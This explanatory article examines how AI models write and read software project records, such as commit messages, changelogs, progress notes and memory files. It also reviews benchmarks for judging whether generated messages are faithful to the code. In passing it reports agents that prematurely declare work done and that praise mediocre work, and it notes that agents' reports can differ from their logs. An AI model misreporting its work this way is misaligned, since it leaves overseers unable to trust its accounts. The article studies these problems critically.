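# Project records written by AI models and their reliability as institutional memory

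## What project records are and how models came to write and read them

Every software project of any size has a written history. Programmers use a version-control program, usually Git, to save the state of the project's files each time they finish a piece of work. Git stores each saved set of changes, called a commit, with an author, a time and a commit message, which is a short description of what changed and, ideally, why. Projects also accumulate descriptions of proposed changes, release notes, progress notes and standing instructions. For decades people wrote and read all of this themselves, and the writing was often bad. Since about 2025, AI models have taken over much of the writing and a good deal of the reading.

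Project records matter because people leave or forget. Institutional memory is what an organisation can still find out about past work and decisions once the people who did the work are gone. Code holds only part of this, because it shows what a program does now but seldom what its author tried first or which outside constraint forced an odd-looking choice. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, calls this lost reasoning the "Decision Shadow" and argues that the commit message is the natural place to keep it.

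### One change and the records made from it

The following example uses a sample commit message from Stetsenko's paper, but the project around it is invented. An application keeps its users logged in with a token, a short-lived digital pass that a separate login service issues. During long operations the token expires, the login service refuses the next request, and the user loses the session without warning. The service signals a refusal with a number code in the 400s, but it doesn't use these codes consistently. The fix is to treat any code in the 400s as a sign that the token may have expired, and to fetch a new one immediately. The change might come from a programmer or from an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files.

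The first record is the diff, the line-by-line list of what the change added and removed. Git computes it from the files, so nobody writes it. If the old line checked for code 401 and the new one checks for any code from 400 to 499, the diff shows both lines. A reviewer will read it, and so will any tool that drafts the commit message.

Whoever made the change then writes the message or has a model write it. Stetsenko's sample opens with the change's purpose, to prevent silent session drops, and explains the inconsistent codes. Of the labelled lines that follow, one states that the application cannot check with the login service whether a token is still valid. Two others give alternatives the author rejected and the reasons (tokens that last 24 hours, for instance, would break the security policy). The author also warns future editors not to narrow the range of codes without checking how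 the login service behaves. The last lines record that the author tested a single expired token and did not test what happens when the login service is slow to start.

Few real messages are like this, and the human record that models are replacing was already incomplete. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, cite one study of five active open-source projects in which about 44% of commit messages lacked sufficient detail, and another of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% of messages were blank.

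The next record is the pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for review with a written description. The description often starts as a copy of the commit messages. A reviewer uses it to decide whether to accept the change and what to check most closely, so if it leaves out the untested slow start, the reviewer may never think to ask about it.

Weeks later a maintainer, a script or a model compiles the changelog, also called release notes, which summarizes for users or maintainers what changed between two versions. Whoever or whatever compiles it may never open a diff. Conventional Commits, a popular format for commit messages, exists partly so that programs can generate changelogs from the messages. The login fix might shrink to a typical changelog line such as "Users no longer lose their session during long operations." An entry in Anthropic's *Claude Science changelog*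 (2026) likewise tells users that a certain installation step now works on corporate networks and where to find the setting, without explaining how the developers arrived at the fix. This serves users well, but a maintainer who treats the changelog as the project's history will miss that explanation.

An agent also leaves texts about its own work. A work report describes what the agent did and established, usually for the person who set the task. A handoff note summarizes the work so that another agent, or the same one in a new session, can continue it. Many projects collect these notes in a progress file, where the login fix might appear as "Session refresh done, tests pass. Next: settings page." The agent that works on the settings page will probably read that line without looking at the fix itself.

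The last kind of record is the instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read at the start of a session. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes how these files grow. When an agent breaks a convention it did not know about, somebody adds the convention to the file. In the example, a later agent narrows the range of codes, sessions start dropping again, and somebody adds the rule "Never narrow the error handling in the login code." The original warning gave a reason and allowed an exception for anyone who had checked the login service first. The rule leaves out both, and it now applies to every session.

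### Models at both ends of the chain

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the clearest figures on how much models write. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that the prospectus does not define "contribution", so it could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also reported in the prospectus that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives the same two figures from the amended filing of November.

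The Decoder reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production systems in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company's leadership estimates its share at more than 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. The production share was in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic is surely an extreme case. The best indication from outside the company shows that the use of coding agents is growing, but not what share of code they write. Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, found that the share of projects on the hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

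These figures do not include commit messages, but an agent that makes a commit normally writes the message too. Stetsenko observes that the message is typically a summary of the diff, which adds nothing to the diff itself. The number of changes makes this problem worse. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying he shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. It is hard to imagine a person writing 27 careful descriptions in a day, or a colleague reading them closely.

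How models read project records gets less attention than how they write them, but may matter more for institutional memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long project will not fit. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post of November 2025, compares the result to a project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic saw agents try to build everything at once and fill their context windows, leaving a half-finished feature without notes, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new agent would see that a lot already existed and prematurely declare the job done.

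Anthropic addressed this by requiring agents to keep records. On the first run, an "initializer" agent writes a setup script, a file named claude-progress.txt for logging what agents have done, and a first commit. It also lists the features the finished program needs and marks them all as failing. In a test project that copied Anthropic's own chat site, the list had over 200 features. Every later session makes some progress and leaves a structured update. A new agent learns the state of the project from the progress file and commit history, which earlier agents wrote.

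Anthropic recommends much the same for long scientific computations in a March 2026 post. The progress file there is confusingly called CHANGELOG.md, though it holds the agent's lab notes, not release notes. Anthropic particularly advises recording failed approaches and why each one failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. This is another example of the Decision Shadow, in this case affecting an agent.

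Better models have changed this arrangement somewhat. When Anthropic rebuilt its setup for long coding runs around a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, its engineer could drop the fresh starts and let the agent work in one continuous session. The agent still relied on a summary, but the summary was no longer in a separate file. Instead, software summarised the earlier part of the conversation in place, a process called compaction, and the agent continued from the shortened version.

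Some of this record-keeping now happens without anyone asking for it. Engineer's Codex's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions* describes how Claude Code saves notes as it works, on subjects such as build commands and debugging patterns, and loads the first 200 lines of its index file, MEMORY.md, into every new session. In May 2026 Anthropic added a scheduled process called "dreaming" to its service for hosted agents. It goes through past sessions and revises the agents' stored memories. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can review the revisions before they take effect or let them through automatically. With the automatic setting, a model can write a note, the dreaming process can rewrite it and a later session can act on it before any person has seen it.

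### Four ways a record can mislead

A record is faithful if the change or log it describes supports every claim in it. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between a message and its diff "message-code inconsistency", which includes messages that omit, exaggerate or misrepresent changes. When judging records, it helps to separate these faults because each needs a different check, and the login fix can illustrate all three.

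Suppose the message reads "Refresh the token on code 401 only," but the diff shows a refresh on any code from 400 to 499. Anyone who compares the two can catch the contradiction, and a competent model should too.

Now suppose the message reads "Tested with a slow-starting login service," but nobody ran such a test. The diff neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so a reviewer who has only the diff can't tell whether it is true. Any evidence would be in the record of which commands ran. The diff often can't settle claims about purpose either. The diff for the login fix would look identical if its author had wanted to hide errors from users.

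An omission is the absence from a record of something its reader needed to know. If the line about the untested slow start were deleted, every remaining sentence would still be true, so the message would still count as faithful. Whether the gap matters depends on the reader. It makes no difference to someone skimming the release notes, but an engineer investigating dropped sessions six months later may lose a day because of it. The worst case Zhang and colleagues describe is an omission in a 2018 commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. The commit message described a routine update, but the diff added a new dependency with a hidden backdoor for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. The backdoor went unnoticed for months.

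A stale record was true when its author wrote it and has since become false. The sample message lists as a constraint that the login service cannot check tokens on request. If the team behind the login service adds that ability next year, the constraint will become false even if nobody has touched the message or the code it came with. Stetsenko argues that a commit message, unlike a separate document, cannot drift out of sync, because Git binds it to the change. But this binding only keeps the message matched to the diff, and statements about the rest of the world can still become outdated. The Lore proposal includes a command that lists constraints that may be out of date, which implies the same limitation. Even the binding between message and change is not permanent, because, as Willison notes, Git comes with tools for rewriting a repository's commit history.

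Research has concentrated on whether a commit message matches its own diff, as the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows. They had models introduce seven kinds of error into accurate messages: the wrong name for a function, file or component, the wrong operation, the wrong purpose, the omission of a significant change, and the addition of a feature that the diff doesn't contain. The benchmark can't cover staleness, because comparing a message with its own diff doesn't reveal whether the message has since become outdated.

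### The account and the log

Commit messages, work reports and progress notes are accounts, meaning that a person or model wrote them. A log is the record of every command, edit and output in an agent's run, which the surrounding software writes automatically, whether or not the agent mentions them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Science distinguishes the two, using "execution log" for the code that produced a result and "memory" for the notes Claude keeps. In the login example, the account reads "tests pass," while the log shows which tests ran, when they ran and what the results were.

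Projects have reason to keep logs as well as the records agents write. Anthropic's March 2026 post on long coding runs reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre, and researchers have since measured how often agents' reports differ from their logs. But logs are a poor substitute for written records because they are long and often aren't shared with the project. Stetsenko notes that the transcript behind a single feature can run to thousands of tokens (the word-fragments in which models read text), while a structured commit message needs about a dozen lines. Alderson explains that Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both save complete session logs in a folder in the user's home directory. The commit message is included in every copy of the project, but the log that could confirm it stays on one person's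 computer unless someone arranges otherwise, for example with git-ai, a tool that links each AI-written line to the model and conversation that produced it.

Accountability here means being able to establish later who did what, why, and on what evidence. For the login fix, that would mean being able to find out a year later which person or agent widened the range of codes, why they did it, and whether anyone had tested the result. In some fields, the law or archival practice demands more of records than this.

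## Benchmarks that compare generated commit messages with human ones

Researchers have mostly judged machine-written commit messages by how closely they resemble what a person wrote. These benchmarks take real commits from public projects and hide the programmer's message, called the reference message, from the model. The model writes its own message from the diff, and a program counts the words and phrases the two messages share. The program does not check either message against the diff, so the score depends only on how closely the model's message matches the reference.

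### How the scores work

The most common score is BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation. It uses runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the generated message's runs that also occur in the reference. BLEU combines the four precisions and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

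If the generated message has c words and the reference has r, the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. This keeps a model from scoring well by generating only one or two safe words. The rest of the formula is a geometric mean of four precisions, so the whole score is zero if any of them is zero.

Suppose a diff adds a null check, which is code that handles a missing value (here, the user), and the reference message is "add null check in login handler." One model writes "remove null check in login handler," which is false. Five of its six words match the reference, as do four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of about 0.76, with no length penalty because the messages are equally long. Another model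 writes "guard against missing user at sign-in," which is true and arguably more helpful than the reference, but scores 0 because it shares no words with it.

This example slightly misrepresents how BLEU is used, because researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017) point out in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation* that BLEU is not recommended for individual sentences. Pooling evens out some of the chance differences in wording, but the false message would still add 14 matching runs to the total, while the true one would add none.

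Other overlap scores match words less strictly. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both messages in the same order, even with gaps. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words. All of them compare the generated message only with the reference, not with the diff.

### Early results, and what produced them

Jiang and colleagues treated writing commit messages as translation from diffs. They started with two million commits from 1,000 popular Java projects and kept only those with short diffs and messages that began with a verb and its object, such as "delete a method." That left 32,000 commits, and they set aside 3,000 of them for testing. Their neural network scored 31.92 out of 100, compared with 3.63 for an older translation program.

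They also paid 20 people, most of them professional programmers, to rate how similar each generated message was in meaning to its reference. The raters did not see the diffs, so they could not tell whether either message was true. Of 983 generated messages, 248 got the lowest score and 234 got the highest.

In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) examined why the network had done so well. They read 200 of its messages and judged 71 good. For 70 of those 71, the training data contained a nearly identical message attached to a similar diff. They also found that about 16% of the test messages were noise. Most of these came from a single automated program at one project, which always wrote "ignore update" and a file name. The rest were human messages such as "update changelog," which add nothing to the list of changed files.

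When Liu and colleagues removed the noise and retrained the network, its score fell from 31.92 to 14.19. Precision for four-word sequences fell the most, from 29.7% to 9.9%, which suggests that much of the original score came from reproducing stock phrases whole.

They then built a competing method that needs no training. It finds the training diff most similar to the new one and copies that diff's message. This took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 38 hours to train the network, and it scored higher on both the original data (38.55) and the cleaned data (16.42). Copying was therefore the best-scoring method so far on the benchmark, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on commit messages as records. A copied message was written about a different change, so it is true of the new one only if the two happen to be alike in the relevant respects.

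Human ratings did not fully correct for this. Liu and colleagues showed their six raters the diffs, but asked them to score each message's similarity to the reference from 0 to 4. In one example from the scoring guide, the reference describes reducing a program's memory and the generated message describes increasing it. The recommended score is 2, which the study counts as medium quality.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* that results depended heavily on choices that papers barely discussed, such as which of three versions of BLEU to use. When the reference is "Fix merge conflicts" and the model writes "fix merge conflicts," the three versions give scores of 0, 25 and 100. The first score is zero because a three-word message has no four-word sequence to match. On some datasets, switching versions changed which model ranked first.

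To choose between the versions, Tao and colleagues had three experts rate 100 messages that the versions scored very differently. The best version, which ignores capital letters and adjusts the counts so that short messages don't automatically score zero, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ratings, and the worst had 0.20. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores put the messages in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) But the experts were again rating similarity to the reference, and the best version still scores the false message in the null-check example above the true one. The false message rises to about 0.80, and the true one stays at 0.

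The choice of data mattered as much. The copying method scored 34.74 on the data of Jiang and colleagues and 9.07 on a dataset without duplicates. Most studies had also divided their commits into training and test sets at random, so a model could train on later commits from the project it was tested on. Average scores fell by 18% to 52%, depending on the model, when Tao and colleagues trained models on older commits and tested them on newer ones, and by 40% to 67% when they tested on projects absent from the training data. A team that adopts a message generator for a new project is also using it on a project absent from the training data, so the published scores were far too optimistic for that team.

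### When the reference is the weaker message

Large language models often write better commit messages than the human references, which is a different problem for these benchmarks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*. They showed each model 16 similar diffs with their human-written messages, then asked it to write a message for a new diff. They compared the models with COME, a smaller model trained specifically to write commit messages.

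On the dataset that Tao and colleagues built, COME had the highest score on all four overlap metrics. Its BLEU score was 25.07, against 18.04 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 18.05 for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the best of the large models (both now long superseded). Three volunteers then rated messages for 100 commits, half of them from newly collected data, without knowing who or what had written them. Their ratings, from 1 to 5 for informativeness, conciseness and expressiveness, reversed the order. On the older dataset, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.08 for informativeness, the human references 3.55 and COME 3.15. GPT-3.5-Turbo had therefore lost BLEU points for differing from messages that the volunteers rated less informative than its own. Wu and colleagues conclude that COME had learned to reproduce the references' faults.

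The models' ranking by overlap score changed from one dataset to another. On newer commits from the same projects, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32.99 and COME 28.63. On projects in other programming languages, COME, retrained for them, was slightly ahead again. The volunteers preferred the large models on both the old and the new data.

Wu and colleagues also read 200 messages from the two best models that had scored zero on every overlap measure. They judged 58.5% of them correct and attributed the zero scores to the measurement, most often because the reference was poor. In one case the reference was just "Update urls.js," while GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "Fix wrong URL for Adobe third party in Czech version." This is more informative, but the diff shows only a general link replaced by a Czech one, not whether the old link was wrong or Adobe had simply added a Czech page. DeepSeek's version was "Update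 Czech third-party URL," which leaves out the reason for the change. Even careful readers can accept a plausible reason as part of a correct description. The other 41.5% were real failures, and in about a quarter of those the model needed information that was not in the diff.

Better-organised projects do not seem to solve the problem of weak references. In *CommitSuite*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 63,533 commits from projects that follow the Conventional Commits format, and used a model to label which messages stated what had changed and which stated why. They checked a 5% sample of the messages that did both. The sample contained 182 messages, which implies that only about 3,600 in the whole collection, roughly 6%, gave both. A generated message that adds a true reason will therefore usually lose points, because the extra words match nothing in the reference. Model-written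 messages are also entering the data used for training and testing, so a smaller share of the references is written by people.

### Models as judges

If the reference is unreliable, a model can instead read the diff and grade the message directly. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this most thoroughly, in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*. They took 400 Python and Java commits and paired each human message with a generated one. To get a wide range of quality, they told the generating models to write bad messages for 20% of the commits. Six experienced developers, who could browse each project's repository, gave every message two scores from 0 to 4, "What" for how accurately it captured the changes and "Why" for how well it explained the reasons for them.

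GPT-4 was given the diff and some scored examples and told to reason step by step. On the generated messages, the rank correlation between its scores and the developers' average ratings was 0.65 for What and 0.78 for Why, much higher than for any overlap score. The correlations for METEOR, the best of the reference-based scores, were 0.42 and 0.20. BLEU's were 0.08 and 0.10, which makes it close to useless for grading single messages. Restricting the test to good references raised METEOR's correlation for What to 0.53 but barely changed BLEU's.

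Zeng and colleagues describe GPT-4's performance as near human level because pairs of developers agreed with each other about as well as GPT-4 agreed with the group. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, since an average of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to correlate with. The deliberately bad messages probably also raised its agreement with the group, because they are easier to spot than ordinary mistakes.

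Zeng and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of overlap scores. They looked for messages on which METEOR and the developers strongly disagreed about What, and found 101 that the developers rated highly and METEOR scored low, but only one the other way round. False messages with high scores, like the one about removing the null check, may therefore be uncommon among messages from large models. METEOR usually erred by undervaluing good messages, most often because the generated and human messages described the same change from different angles, for instance by what it let users do and by which functions it touched.

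A judge also has to grade consistently. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 400 human messages three times each. About three quarters of the paired grades were identical, and 97% of pairs for What and 92% for Why were within one point. When they reworded messages without changing the meaning, more than 93% of grades stayed within a point. They accept a one-point difference, but on a five-point scale that can separate "acceptable" from "good." They therefore warn against using such grades for fine comparisons, such as an average of 3.78 against 3.71.

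GPT-4 showed little sign of favouring machine-written text. It scored its own rewordings of human messages only 0.08 points higher than the originals. However, in 25 pairs that the developers had rated equally on What, it scored the generated message 0.32 points higher on average. That sample is too small to settle whether GPT-4 is biased, and the question deserves a larger test because models now write, read and grade these records.

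### Why overlap scores survive

Overlap scores remain standard. *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with rival systems on 7,522 commits using BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, CIDEr and a score based on sentence meaning, all of which depend on a reference message. The paper's human ratings cover 50 commits.

There are good reasons to use overlap scores. They cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. GPT-4 cost Zeng and colleagues about eight cents a message, which is far cheaper than six days of developers' time but adds up over thousands of commits and repeated experiments. BLEU can also be defended as a way to rank similar systems, even if its absolute values mean little, because a poor reference should lower both scores equally when two systems use the same model and write in much the same style.

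The results of Xiong and colleagues can be used to test that argument. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in eight versions that differed only in what the model received besides the diff. The extra material was code connected to the change ("structure"), code that serves the same function ("function"), and past diffs with their human messages ("examples"). The table lists the versions from lowest to highest BLEU score. The human ratings are for comprehensiveness, meaning how accurately and fully the message summarised the change.

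| Extra material | BLEU (1,000 commits) | Human rating, 0–4 (50 commits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.92 | 2.65 |
| Function | 10.96 | 3.05 |
| Structure | 11.01 | 2.78 |
| Structure and function | 11.06 | 3.17 |
| Examples | 12.30 | 2.96 |
| Function and examples | 12.66 | 3.14 |
| Structure and examples | 12.86 | 3.01 |
| All three | 13.05 | 3.34 |

BLEU scores and human ratings put the same version first and the same version last, but they rank the six in between very differently. The rank correlation is about 0.62 across all eight versions and only about 0.09 across the middle six. Some of the differences between versions are small enough to be chance. But among the three versions that combine two kinds of material, the one with structure and examples has the highest BLEU score and the lowest human rating, and the paper's confidence intervals indicate that its lower rating is probably real.

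Examples probably raise overlap by giving the model the phrasing that a project's programmers use, whether or not the model interprets the change more accurately. BLEU also rose by about 40% when Wu and colleagues replaced random examples with similar ones.

BLEU did worse at comparing different kinds of system. CCT5, an older model trained on code changes, beat plain DeepSeek-V3.2 on BLEU in Java, C++ and Python, but the raters scored it lower for comprehensiveness, at 1.90 against 2.65. The defence of BLEU therefore holds for large differences between versions of one system, where it can serve as a quick check during development, but not for the close comparisons that papers usually report.

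Other metrics besides BLEU are also easy to compute and repeatable. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Tsvetkov and colleagues of how much editing GPT-4's messages needed before they were fit to submit. BLEU and METEOR tracked the amount of editing only weakly. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, tracked it best.

### Whether anyone scored truth

A record used for accountability is useful only if it is true, but generated commit messages can score higher on BLEU even when more of them are false. Most human ratings don't address this problem, because the raters were judging something other than whether the messages were true.

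| Study | What raters scored | Where truth came in |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Similarity to the reference | Nowhere |
| Liu and colleagues | Similarity to the reference | Nowhere |
| Tao and colleagues | Similarity to the reference | Nowhere |
| Wu and colleagues | Informativeness, conciseness, expressiveness | No scale of its own |
| Zeng and colleagues | What, Why | Part of What |
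| Xiong and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, rationality, explanation of impact, conciseness, expressiveness | Part of the first three |

The later studies do measure accuracy, but they combine it with completeness in a single score. An accurate but incomplete message can therefore get a 2, as can a detailed message with one error. The difference matters to a maintainer, who will go back to the diff after reading the incomplete message but may trust the detailed one without checking.

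The framework of Wan and colleagues comes closest to judging completeness and truth separately. It needs no reference message. A model answers five yes-or-no questions about each message, on rationality, comprehensiveness, non-redundancy, authenticity and logicality, so a message can pass on comprehensiveness and fail on authenticity. Judging by its name, authenticity is the closest thing to a test of truth in any of these studies. The model's answers agreed closely with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.849 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

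Even a separate question about truth can't cover claims that the diff leaves open, such as the one about testing in the login example.

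## Studies that check generated commit messages against the code

A smaller body of research compares generated messages with the diffs and counts the false ones. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had three models write messages for the same 268 commits and judged all 804 messages by hand. The commits came from CommitBench, a collection drawn from about 72,000 GitHub projects in six programming languages. (This Liu is not the Liu of the 2018 copying study.)

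### How often small models misdescribed a change

Two of the authors classified each message with a decision tree. They accepted it if it meant the same as the human-written reference. Otherwise, they checked whether it clearly conflicted with the diff, the task or itself. If it did, they labeled it a "hallucination," the field's term for output that contradicts a model's input or has no basis in it. They labeled the remaining messages either informative or too vague to be useful. They used "unsure" for messages that nobody could judge without more facts about the project, for instance because they gave a reason that the diff could neither confirm nor rule out.

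| Judgement | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the reference | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Different but informative | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Too vague to be useful | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Unsure | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| False | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |
| BLEU score on the full test set | 17.45 | 15.06 | 15.37 |

Nearly all the false messages misdescribed the diff, while a few contradicted themselves or only copied code. One false message described a change to Nomad, a program that assigns computing jobs to machines. The diff added support for versions below 3, using the condition "< 3." The model wrote "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3," although the condition excludes version 3. An engineer tracing a fault in version 3 would start from this commit by mistake, and one working on version 2 might overlook it.

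The false rates are minimums, because some of the unsure messages were presumably also false. If all of them were false, the rates would be 38.0% for Llama, 29.5% for Qwen and 25.1% for CCT5.

CCT5 had the highest BLEU score but wrote more false messages than Qwen, so the model with the highest BLEU score was not the most faithful. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap is only about 14 messages out of 268, which could be chance, and the order would reverse if most of the unsure messages were false. CCT5 also wrote the most vague messages, and a vague message contains little that could be wrong.

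The annotators often disagreed, even with the diff in front of them. In a first trial on commit messages, their agreement was 0.30 by Cohen's kappa. It rose to 0.38 after they refined the guidelines and to 0.96 after they discussed their differences. The last figure reflects agreement reached through discussion, so it doesn't show that two people would reach the same answer separately. They then split the remaining messages between them and checked each other's work.

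Two features of the decision tree inflate the rates. A message that matched the reference passed at the first question, so a model that repeated a mistake in the programmer's own message still counted as right. The tree also has no label for omissions. The guidelines treat a message as informative if it covers some of the change, even when it overlooks other parts or gives no reason for the change.

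All three models were small even for 2025. CCT5 has 220 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the other two have 7 to 8 billion. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam left out commercial models because of the cost. They used versions trained further on CommitBench's human-written messages, because these had better BLEU scores than the same models given only instructions. That training may have encouraged false messages, because people often mention things that aren't in the diff, and a model trained to imitate them from diffs alone learns to guess at those things.

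### Newer models

In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. Two people with software development experience rated the messages for 50 commits without knowing where they came from. A correctness score of 5 meant that the diff or the linked issue (a bug report or request in the project's tracker) supported every statement. A 3 allowed for minor errors or unsupported information, and a 2 meant major factual errors.

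Given only the diff, the models averaged between 4.55 and 4.65, while the original human messages averaged 4.01. We can't calculate how many messages were false from these averages, but we can estimate an upper limit. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning averaged 0.35 points below the perfect score of 5, and a rating of 3 is two points below it, so at most 17.5% of its ratings can have been 3 or lower. The real share is probably well below that, because some of the shortfall must have come from 4s. But the limit is higher than Qwen's false rate of 14.2%, so the result is consistent with newer models being more faithful but doesn't prove it.

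It also does not show that people write less truthful messages than models do, because the raters could check statements only against the diff and the issue. A programmer would have lost points for giving a true reason that came up only in a meeting.

### Detecting false messages automatically

Nobody can check every message by hand, so Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam also tested whether simple measurements could identify the false ones. They tried 26 measurements, including the message's overlap with the reference message, its similarity to the diff, a model's confidence in each word, and how strongly the words depended on the changed lines.

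The best single measurement in the comparison, the similarity between message and diff, had a ROC-AUC of 61.7%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen false message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Unexpectedly, messages that resembled the code more closely were somewhat more likely to be false.

A figure below 50% means that a measurement works better in reverse. BLEU's was 35.4%, so treating a low BLEU score as the warning sign gives 64.6%, slightly better than the official winner. BLEU therefore provides some information about whether a message is true, although part of this effect comes from the decision tree, which accepted any message that meant the same as the reference. BLEU also can't be used to check a new commit, which has no reference message.

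Combining several measurements in one formula raised the ROC-AUC to 75.3%, and leaving out those that need a reference made almost no difference. This improved the ranking of messages by how suspicious they are, but the formula was right only 77.8% of the time when it sorted them into true and false. Approving every message would have been right about 79% of the time, because about a fifth of them were false.

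A model's confidence, which is one part of the formula, is not always a sign that its message is sound. When Qwen was more confident, its messages were more likely to be sound, as one would expect, but when Llama was more confident, its messages were more likely to be false. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam suggest that Llama is overconfident.

A language model can also read the message and the diff and decide whether they match. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, CodeFuse-CommitEval, to test this. They took 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors of the seven kinds described earlier in the messages. Claude then wrote its own message for each diff, and they kept only the original messages that agreed with Claude's and the altered messages that disagreed with it. This left 32,160 sound messages and 19,967 wrong ones. When they checked 700 of the altered messages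 by hand, 694 were wrong as intended.

Six openly available models then judged every message, and Zhang and colleagues report three averages:

- recall of 85.95%, which they define as the share of wrong messages that the models flagged
- precision of 80.28%, the share of flagged messages that were really wrong
- specificity of 63.8%, the share of sound messages that the models passed

These labels appear to be reversed. The paper also gives the share of each kind of planted error that each model caught. For all six models, the average of those shares, weighted by the number of messages of each kind, matches the figure printed as specificity, not the one printed as recall. The models therefore caught 63.8% of the wrong messages and passed 85.95% of the sound ones, and 80.28% of the messages they passed were sound. Consistent with this reading, 1,272 of the 1,507 messages that all six models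 misjudged were wrong messages that they had passed.

In the corrected results, the models missed more than a third of the wrong messages, and Llama 3.1 8B caught only 22% of them. This reverses the practical conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, who write that models are good at catching wrong messages but raise too many alarms about sound ones. They describe Llama 3.1 8B as flagging too much.

### How many alarms would be false

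How useful such a checker is depends on what share of the messages are wrong. In the benchmark, 38% were wrong, far more than in most real projects. The table applies the corrected averages to 1,000 messages, with 63.8% of wrong messages caught and 14.05% of sound ones flagged by mistake.

| | If 2% are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages caught | 13 of 20 | 128 of 200 |
| Sound messages flagged | 138 of 980 | 112 of 800 |
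| Share of alarms that are false | 91.5% | 46.8% |
| Share of unflagged messages that are wrong | 0.9% | 9.5% |

If the figures are used as Zhang and colleagues label them, the share of alarms that are false would be even higher, at 95.4% and 62.8%. A better model helps only a little. The most accurate of the six, gpt-oss-20B, caught 79.9% of the wrong messages and flagged 10.9% of the sound ones, so 86.9% of its alarms would be false at the lower error rate and 35.2% at the higher one.

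An error rate of 20% is close to what Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam found for small models. At that rate, about half the alarms are genuine, so a maintainer would have good reason to check each one. At 2%, which represents a much better writer, a maintainer would dismiss about eleven false alarms for each real error, and people who get that many tend to stop reading them. A checker that is good enough for a poor writer can therefore become a nuisance when the writer improves.

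The checker still helps find errors. At the 2% error rate, someone who read the 151 flagged messages would find 13 of the 20 errors, compared with about three if they read 151 messages at random. That may be worth the effort for a security audit, but probably not for everyday commits.

Checking messages may also be harder in real projects than on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues kept an original message only if Claude, looking at the diff alone, wrote something equivalent. That removed more than a third of the originals, many of which were probably correct but contained information from outside the diff. Such messages would be common in practice, and a checker might well flag them. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own.

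### The reason for a change

The models did worst on messages that described the change correctly but gave a false purpose. The table shows the share of each type of planted error that was caught, first averaged over all six models and then for Kimi-K2, which caught the most overall.

| Planted error | Average of six models | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | 72.8% | 91.0% |
| Wrong component | 69.0% | 91.5% |
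| Invented extra change | 66.1% | 94.3% |
| Wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 65.7% | 82.3% |
| Significant change left out | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| Wrong function | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Wrong purpose | 47.0% | 67.4% |

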